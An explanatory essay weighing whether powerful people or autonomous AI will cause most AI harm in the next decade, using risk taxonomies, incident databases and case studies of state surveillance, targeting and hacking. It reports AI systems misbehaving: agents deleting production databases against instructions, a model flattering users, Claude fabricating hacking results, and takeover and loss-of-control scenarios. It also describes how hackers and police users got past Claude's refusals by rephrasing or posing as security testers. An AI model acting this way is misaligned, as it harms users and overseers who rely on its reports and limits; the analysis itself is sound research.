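# Whether powerful people or autonomous AI will cause most AI harm in the next decade

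## The two sources of harm and what it means for one to dominate

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety and governance disagree about where the worst effects of AI will come from between now and about 2036. Some expect heads of state, armies, security agencies and company leaders to use AI for harmful ends. Others expect AI systems to do harm by acting in ways nobody asked for. The extreme case of human misuse is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. The extreme case of AI systems acting on their own is an AI takeover, in which they seize decisive power over people for themselves.

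One can worry about both sources of harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI far more capable than people would threaten catastrophe if it did not pursue its designers' goals, and also if it did, because some people's goals are malicious or thoughtless. The dispute is therefore about how much of the harm each source will cause. The answer affects how much effort governments and companies should put into laws, courts and checks on officeholders, which restrain people, and how much into better training and closer monitoring, which restrain AI.

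### The terms

Misuse is harm caused by a person deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end. Fraud is an everyday example. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior government officials and try to get hold of accounts, sensitive information or money. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone performs such a task with AI than without it.

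A powerful actor is a person or organization with large resources or authority, such as a head of state, an army, a security agency or the leader of an AI company. An interior ministry that uses face recognition to identify demonstrators in footage is a powerful actor, but a lone scammer who clones voices is not, though both misuse AI. Evidence about scammers is a poor guide to misuse by ministries. A company can train its model to refuse a scammer's request, but that does little to stop a government with its own system or a chief executive whose staff can remove the safeguard.

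An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, code or other software. Someone planning a holiday can give an agent dates and a budget and leave it to search for flights, compare hotels and fill in the booking forms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds in its definition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". The agent therefore makes many choices itself between receiving the instruction and producing the result.

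Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. "Pursues" here means a steady tendency in the system's behaviour, and implies nothing about feelings. Flattery is a familiar example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model agreed with the user's view 80% of the time, possibly because the people who rated answers during training gave higher ratings to answers that matched their own opinions.

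Autonomous AI harm is harm that results from an AI system's own choice of actions and that no developer or user intended. The World Internet Conference reports that in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. Autonomous AI harm involves actual damage, whereas misalignment is a disposition that may never hurt anyone. The deletion fell far short of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

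Small differences in how misuse and misalignment are defined can decide the question. Shah and colleagues count an act as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. By that definition, a company head who uses the firm's own model for a coup commits no misuse, and neither does an army that builds its own targeting system, so a tally would miss much of the harm that powerful actors do. Bengio and colleagues allow misalignment to mean conflict with the values of "society as a whole". An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders would then be misaligned, and the dictator's crimes would be counted as harm from autonomous AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* broadens misuse to include reckless deployment as well as intentional harm. The definitions above avoid all three shifts because misuse requires a harmful purpose, whoever built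 the system, and misalignment is relative to developers and users only.

### Accidents, competition and the ways of sorting harm

Some harms fit neither category. In an accident, neither a person nor an AI system intends the harm, and the system goes wrong because it lacks information or skill. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance.

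Other harms arise from competition or institutions and have no single culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the European railways of 1914 as an example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons.

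Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks into accident, misuse and structure according to what would have to change to reduce them. The misuse category focuses on a malicious person's motives or access, and the accident category on an engineer's care and competence. A risk is structural if changing any one party's behaviour would leave it about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

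Real cases can fall under more than one of these headings. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The apparent accident therefore involved negligence, and competition contributed to that negligence. A commenter on the blog post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* takes the post to mean that a substantial part of the risk to humanity's survival, maybe the majority, comes from negligent events like this, which nobody intends and which fit neither label.

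In the 2019 scheme, "accident" covers anything an AI system does that people did not intend. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind split accidents into misalignment and mistakes, which gives them four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They class a case as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system "knew" it was causing harm its developer did not want. They use "knew" very broadly, to cover any case where the reason for the harmful output lay in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. If an AI jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the missing fact lay outside the system. The database deletion is harder to classify. The agent had the instruction to pause, but an observer cannot tell from the damage whether anything inside the agent represented the harm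 its command would do. This will often be unclear from incident records. The researchers also describe the four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

A third scheme codes causes separately. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing taxonomies and gave each risk three codes:

- entity: a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear;
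- intent: whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal;
- timing: before or after deployment.

AI systems were the cause in 41% of the entries and humans in 39%. 34% of the entries were intentional and 35% unintentional. The catalogue has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

The near tie reflects what authors have written down, not how often the harms occur, which is a matter for incident databases. The catalogue also splits powerful actors across categories. When Slattery and colleagues group the risks by subject, concentration of power (4% of entries) falls under socioeconomic harms, separate from malicious actors and misuse (16%). The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, which obscures responsibility further. Its area for catastrophic and existential risks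 includes both people who gain dangerous capabilities through AI and systems that escape human control, and it leaves out military uses.

### Should the line between misuse and misalignment go?

All these schemes assume that one can distinguish a person's actions from a machine's. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping that assumption. He argued that people use AI while it is a tool, but once AI systems are agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. Events would then unfold much as they would if the AI had acted without being told to, with only the first step being different.

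He gave a technical argument and a political one. The technical argument is that defences against the two dangers overlap. Monitoring an AI's behaviour needs much the same machinery as monitoring its users. Checking whether a model that behaves well now will switch to another policy later is like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in it. Secret messages between AI systems pose the same problem as jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's safeguards, since in both cases an input leads a model to do something bad.

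The political argument is that an actor's size matters more than its nature. States have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have AI even if developers restrict freely available models. People usually discuss bioweapons as a danger from terrorists using those models, and conclude that developers should restrict them. Someone who worries about states might want open models, because defenders could use them. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo would therefore speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and would usually leave open who is in charge.

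We can test the proposal by asking two questions about a harmful event. The first is whether the harm would disappear if the person behind it were well-meaning. The second is whether it would disappear if the person stayed the same but the AI were replaced with an equally able one that did only what its developer and user wanted. With the cloned voices, an honest caller would remove the harm, but a more obedient AI would not. With the deleted database, the user already meant well, and only a change in the AI would have helped. Ngo's merger fits neither pattern, and cases like it are common.

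*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives a thought experiment in which a person and an AI both contribute to the harm. A businessman, Bob, considers buying an AI that will make his firm thrive. He suspects that if everyone does so, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years and leave a worthless future, and he buys it anyway. Bob would have no part in the harm if he cared about the distant future, because he would decline to buy the AI, or if the AI had no aims of its own, because it would not accumulate the world's resources. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together. The problem is also partly structural, since one buyer's refusal would change little. Shah and colleagues describe another joint case, in which a misaligned AI gets a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions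 the reverse, scenarios in which misuse enables misalignment. Joint cases should become more common as people give agents longer and vaguer tasks.

Merging the two categories would hide a trade-off between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an operator cannot use an AI to set up a dictatorship unless the AI reliably does what the operator wants. Work that makes systems obey can thus reduce the danger from the AI itself while increasing the danger from whoever commands it. They do not think this is inevitable, since some alignment methods could in principle avoid it, but they argue that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A forecaster also needs different evidence for each source of harm. Forecasting harm by powerful people requires evidence about rulers' motives and the strength of institutions, while forecasting harm by autonomous AI requires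 evidence about how trained models behave. The distinction is therefore worth keeping, provided that cases involving both sources are counted as joint. Ngo's point about scale holds either way, and it is a good reason to separate powerful actors from small ones.

### Three measures of dominance

Even when every case has been assigned to one of the two sources, "most harm" has more than one meaning. The simplest measure is the number of incidents from each source, where an incident usually means a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The drawback is that a wrongly deleted file counts as much as a massacre.

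Expected harm takes size into account. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the standard way to combine them is to multiply and add:

expected harm = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃ + …

Here n is the expected number of events of one kind over the period, and s is their average severity. For an event that can happen only once, n is its probability.

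The remaining measure is the chance of an extreme or irreversible outcome. People who think no amount of ordinary damage adds up to a permanent loss for humanity will care about this most. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, place loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They call minor events "deviations", costly but containable ones "bounded loss of control", and human extinction "strict loss of control". The same axes can be applied to harm by people. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI could make authoritarian rule more stable than it has ever been. A regime that nobody can remove ranks high on persistence, even if it kills far fewer people than extinction would.

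Which source ranks as more harmful can depend on how harm is measured. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. One unit is the harm of one small event.

| Over ten years (invented numbers) | Harm per event | Powerful actors | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small events | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Large events | 10,000 | 8 | 1 |
| Extreme event | 1,000,000 | 1% chance | 2% chance |
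| Number of events | | about 1,008 | about 10,001 |
| Expected harm | | 91,000 | 40,000 |

Autonomous AI leads ten to one in number of events and two to one in the chance of an extreme outcome. Powerful actors lead by more than two to one in expected harm, with 1,000 + 80,000 + 10,000 = 91,000 against 10,000 + 10,000 + 20,000 = 40,000 for autonomous AI.

The middle result is also sensitive to assumptions about the extreme event. Autonomous AI would lead on expected harm as well if that event were worth more than 6.1 million units instead of one million, or if autonomous AI's chance of causing it were above 7.1% instead of 2%. Two people could agree on every ordinary harm of the decade and still disagree about which source dominates, because their estimates of the chance of this unprecedented event differ by a few percentage points.

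"Most" can also mean more than the other source or more than half of all AI harm. Suppose accidents and structural harms add another 100,000 units to the table. Powerful actors would still cause more than twice as much expected harm as autonomous AI, but only 39% of the total.

### What the next decade covers

The next decade runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036. Many published forecasts have other end dates, often 2030 or 2100, and converting between them requires an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. For example, if a hypothetical forecast gives a 10% chance by the end of 2100, 74 years after the decade begins, a constant hazard rate implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^(10/74), or about 1.4%, within ten years and about 0.7% within five. But a constant rate is a poor guess for a technology that is changing fast.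 Much of the 10% may fall before 2036 if the danger depends on systems that arrive in 2030, but hardly any of it will if they arrive in 2050. Estimating when each danger becomes possible requires a separate timing model.

Using forecasts that cover different periods also biases the comparison. A five-year forecast favours harms that need only present systems and people who already hold power, whereas a forecast to the end of the century leaves time for AI far more capable than today's. Comparing a five-year estimate for coups with an end-of-century estimate for AI takeover therefore makes takeover look relatively more likely, regardless of the evidence for either.

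Forecasts with the same end date can also differ in when they were made and what they predict. Among the forecasts that Shah and colleagues collect, one by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 gave a 15% chance by 2036 of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Two years later she gave a 15% chance by 2030. Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast gave an 8% chance by 2036 of programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. To get from any of these to a forecast of harm by 2036, a forecaster must still estimate who will have such systems, what those people will do with them and how the systems will behave.

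## What the databases of AI incidents count

The number of incidents is the simplest measure of dominance and the one with public records. Well-known records include the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI Incident Tracker of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. All three rely on published reports, mostly in the news. The MIT tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database and collects no reports of its own, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

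### From news report to entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) requires only an alleged harm or near harm, so an entry is not a finding of fact. The database excludes dangers that have not yet led to an event, however serious. Under its editors' guide, the event must be specific, and the harm must go beyond ordinary friction and be something that would not have happened without the AI. Editors also check that a later article or lawsuit about an old event does not become a new entry.

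The OECD uses language models to identify AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into one event. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, and a small model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and if the article labels differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common article label. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from leading outlets and writes the title, summary and severity rating. It also compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges duplicates.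 Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry.

The OECD monitor narrows about 1,000 AI-related events a day to around ten incidents and hazards by one of the OECD's figures, or 30 by another. In early December 2026 it held about 19,565 entries, but that total is not a count of harms because it includes hazards, some of which are only warnings. In September 2026, for example, the monitor logged an article about possible AI espionage and cyberattacks that reported no actual harm.

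The MIT tracker adds categories and severity scores to the AI Incident Database. In the process described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model (then Claude Sonnet) first reads the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns codes from the AI Risk Repository, the catalogue by Slattery and colleagues. The model then rates the severity of the harm in each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and civil rights. It rates severity from the structured list of harms alone, because commentary in news articles had contributed to wrong ratings. By November 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

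### The totals

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 in 2024. The annual count was below 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) put the 2024 figure 56.4% above that of 2023, which was therefore about 149. These totals can change because editors keep adding incidents to past years. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The OECD count is higher because the monitor searches the news automatically in many languages, while the AI Incident Database relies on submissions and human editors.

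The AI Incident Database has kept adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly series by one of the database's editors, covered 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next three round-ups covered 108, 109 and 148. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1828, which was 210 higher than at the end of July.

The best-known breakdown comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Its figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, of which it put 35% under malicious actors and 22% under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Among incidents from 2025, the malicious share was 57%. The tracker tagged 51% of all incidents "intentional". The newer version, with 1,600 incidents, ranks the categories in the same order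 and again classes about half of the incidents as intentional.

Reported AI incidents have shifted towards deliberate harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that between 2021 and 2025 the shares of fraud, intentional incidents and incidents with a human cause rose, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, TIME, 2026) reports an eightfold rise in malicious cases since 2022. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

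Atherton's round-ups for 2026 sort new entries by theme. The February to April round-up lists failures of AI agents separately from cyber misuse, but the May to July round-up combines them.

| New entries in the AI Incident Database | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | 12 |
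| Sexual imagery and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Public authorities and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Agent failures and cyber misuse | 12 (7 + 5) | 11 |
| Other | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

### Who the recorded offenders are

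The people in the malicious entries are mostly not powerful, although the 57% share seems to favour the view that people rather than AI systems will do most of the harm. The tracker's category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation covers any use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others. According to the AI Incident Database's category descriptions, that includes plagiarism, blackmail and sexual images made to humiliate someone. In a typical entry, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to get a couple in Florida to pay a fake vet's bill. Some offenders work on a much larger scale, but even they have no public office, army or AI company. Prosecutors in Taipei, for example, indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 victims.

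Without the fraud category, 97 malicious cases remain, or about 8% of all incidents. They include influence campaigns, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. An earlier run of the classification, on 988 incidents, divided malicious cases more finely. Of its 283 malicious cases, 193 were fraud and manipulation, 84 were disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and six were cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined.

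Even the 97 is not a count of powerful actors, since the tracker has no code for how much power an offender has. Like the catalogue whose codes it uses, it spreads powerful actors across several categories that also include other offenders. In Atherton's round-up for May to July 2026, the political group contains both covert campaigns by accounts linked to China and a former city council candidate who allegedly invented endorsements. The group for public authorities is not a count of misuse by the state either, because it includes unintended malfunctions. For February to April, Atherton lists in that group a phone line at Washington state's licensing department that reportedly failed to serve callers in Spanish.

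Autonomous AI harm is just as hard to find in the numbers. In the run on 988 incidents, 261 came under AI system safety, failures and limitations, but 253 of those involved a system that lacked capability or robustness, such as a car that fails to detect a cyclist. The other eight came under the category's remaining headings, one of which is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals. The code for the cause doesn't isolate autonomous harm either. It was "AI" in 699 of the 988 cases, but only 572 cases lacked the tag "intentional", so at least 127 of the 699 were tagged intentional. "AI" in this scheme can mean only that the harm came from a system's output, including output that somebody asked for.

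Most of the recorded cases therefore fit neither side of the dispute, because they involve ordinary criminals or systems that were not good enough at their task. The rising share of misuse is evidence that cheap image, video and voice generators have made fraud easier, but it is very weak evidence about harm caused by heads of state, generals or company leaders.

### Press attention and secrecy

The databases miss some kinds of harm more than others, so their counts may not reflect how common each kind is. A fraud victim notices the missing money and can go to the police or a newspaper, but a person under secret surveillance may never find out, and the agency responsible can classify the evidence. A company whose agent has damaged its systems may prefer to keep quiet. Laboratories can also keep failures during testing to themselves, and only 2% of the incidents in the tracker date from before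 a system's deployment. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. Secrecy therefore hides harm caused by powerful people as well as harm caused by autonomous AI, and the databases do not show which it hides more.

The databases also reflect what journalists and editors choose to cover. Stanford HAI finds that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets in six countries gave priority to different AI risks. According to the AI Incident Database's review of entries from mid-2025, antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok received heavy coverage, while influence operations in regions of conflict received little.

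One editor's choice of where to search can change the count for a whole category. While following Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had overlooked. Of the 25 political entries for May to July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. The rise in political entries from 16 to 25 calls for the same caution, because without the Kosovo entries the count would have fallen to 11.

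A dedicated search for misbehaving AI likewise finds far more cases than a general database does. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a count by the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. The observatory found more than 300 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, nearly double the number in June. The OECD monitor logged the news about these cases as a single incident. In the three months to July, the AI Incident Database added 11 entries for agent failures and cyber misuse combined. The observatory's figure and the database's measure different things, since a lie or an ignored instruction may do no damage. Still, comparing the observatory's count with a general database's count of state misuse would mean comparing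 a dedicated search with a casual one.

### Missing denominators

The incident databases don't measure how much AI is used, so they can't give a rate like air accidents per mile flown. A rise from 233 incidents to 362 might mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more journalists write about them. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the increase. The OECD's figures also suggest this, since incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI even as their number has grown.

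The lack of a denominator matters even more when comparing kinds of offender. There are about 200 national governments and a far larger, unknown number of scammers. The average government could misuse AI much more often than the average scammer, and governments would still account for only a small share of the entries. For AI agents, the useful figure would be harmful actions per thousand tasks, but the databases do not record how many tasks agents carry out.

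### Classification errors

Sorting errors have little effect on the main result. Fraud would lose its majority among malicious incidents only if at least 116 of the 329 fraud cases belonged in other categories. The counts for rare categories are much more sensitive to errors. If the model misplaced just 1% of the 988 incidents, about ten would move, which is more than the eight incidents in the remainder that includes AI pursuing its own goals.

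Some cases are ambiguous. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a machine-written summary in which the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data after misinterpreting a task, which suggests a lack of capability. The machine-written reason for the label, on the same page, is the agent's "autonomous decision", which suggests autonomous AI harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable.

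Severity scores are even less reliable. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents may have had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least that closely, but agreement of 0.31 is too weak to show that the models are accurate, and ten incidents are too few to show how they handle rare cases.

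### Small events and large ones

The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Florida puppy scam and one for a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. The Taiwanese romance scam, which had 20,000 victims, is also one entry, as is the case of a man in India who lost about $2,000 in a voice-cloning scam.

The severity scores only partly correct for this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that malicious actors have also gained a larger share of the incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories at once, so malicious use is not confined to trivial cases. Estimating expected harm requires a common unit, but Mylius does not treat a score in one category as equal to the same score in another, so a high rating for financial loss cannot simply be added to a high rating for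 physical harm. Anyone who wants to compare powerful actors with autonomous AI by the size of the harm has to examine the large cases one by one.

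## Harm from AI used by states, armies and companies so far

The large cases of 2025 and 2026 include the bombing of a school, a surveillance system for a whole country's mobile networks and the theft of government data. A state or an army used AI in each, but that does not show that AI caused the harm. The harm AI added is the harm that happened minus the harm that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so an estimate has to rest on what the same actors did before, what they used AI for and whether they could have done it by other means.

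Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic can see what its users asked for, which outside investigators rarely can. But it selected the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it usually can't see what happens in an operation once the results leave its platform.

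### Military targeting and autonomous weapons

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. It killed at least 157 people, 120 of them pupils, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the toll at over 170. In the wider campaign, US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

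The mistake about the school predated the AI. The US military had classified the site as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

Pentagon investigators attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent data. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, traces the findings to Bloomberg. As of late September, the US had not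 publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

One can reasonably argue that AI did not contribute to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A planner working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools.

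AI may have added to the deaths by speeding up the campaign and by leading staff to trust software too much. Semafor reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* says that, according to reports, the site was not re-checked because the campaign's opening phase moved so fast. In a slower campaign, someone might have had time to look at a recent photograph. Staff may also have relied on the software to catch old data instead of checking for themselves. The public evidence does not show whether none, some or all of the deaths would have been avoided without AI.

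An incident database can hide this uncertainty. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), an early March entry with a machine-written summary, attributes wrongful strikes on civilian sites to "algorithmic errors". The investigators reportedly found instead that people relied on the system too much.

The strike belongs in any count of harm that powerful actors have done while using AI, but perhaps not in a count of deliberate misuse. There is no public evidence that anyone meant to kill children, so their deaths look like an accident within a deliberate attack. The Asser Institute takes a harsher view, arguing that the lack of precautions was so obvious that the planners could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

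Anthropic's weapons cases concern development, not use. A cell in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Freelancers in Russia worked on a swarm of explosive drones whose onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. They had got as far as simulations and code on real circuit boards. Anthropic does not consider them a state entity and could not verify their claims that the defence ministry funded them.

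In both projects, people who already had the hardware used Claude in place of programmers. So far it has sped up the development of weapons that may never work, and Anthropic describes no casualties from either project.

### Surveillance, censorship and repression

The largest surveillance case is in Mali, where one Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model to do most of the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, flags people who use encryption, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account,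 but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local computers with a local model.

Surveillance on this scale is itself a harm, and whether it led to worse harm is unknown. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

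Without AI, Mali's intelligence service might have hired engineers or bought a system from a vendor. Such vendors existed before Claude could do this work. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account, apparently run by or for S2T, that was using Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. If Mali's service could not have afforded either option, it could not have obtained the platform without AI. Otherwise, AI saved it time and money.

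In China, AI has taken over work that security offices were already doing. Anthropic describes an intelligence unit that collects information on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures. The unit once had many teams of analysts, and now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many the old teams produced, so it is unclear how much surveillance AI added, or whether it only reduced the staff needed.

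Other cases came closer to repression of particular people. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy had Claude name ten private citizens as targets for "control", which covers coercive interviews, close monitoring and stopping people from petitioning the authorities. Claude had refused a related request but complied when the user rephrased it. In Iran, an organisation with ties to the security services claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and obtained the names of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic does not report what happened to the people on either list.

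The evidence on censorship is thinner. A second Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that mass-reports Telegram accounts, and a Chinese operation planned a similar campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. There is no record that either effort silenced anyone.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The cases support his claim. But cost has always limited how many people a state can watch. A security service that could once afford to follow only the leaders of a banned movement may now be able to follow its members too, which would add to the harm even though the target group is the same.

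### Espionage by state-linked hackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI in state hacking. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attack methods, describes the group's link to China only as likely.

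The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched the networks for weaknesses, broke in, collected login details and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, such as login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

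Anthropic puts the AI's share of the tactical work at 80–90% and the human share of the total effort at 10–20%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the intrusions AI added, assuming that "a handful" means four, that every target takes equal effort, and that successes rise in proportion to targets attempted. Without AI, the same staff could have covered three to six of the 30 targets and would have broken into 0.4 to 0.8 of them on average. AI would then have added 3.2 to 3.6 of the four intrusions. The true number could be lower, because a state without AI could have assigned more staff.

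| Staff the group would have used without AI | Targets attempted | Intrusions without AI | Intrusions AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people | 3–6 | 0.4–0.8 | 3.2–3.6 |
| Enough for half the work | 15 | 2 | 2 |
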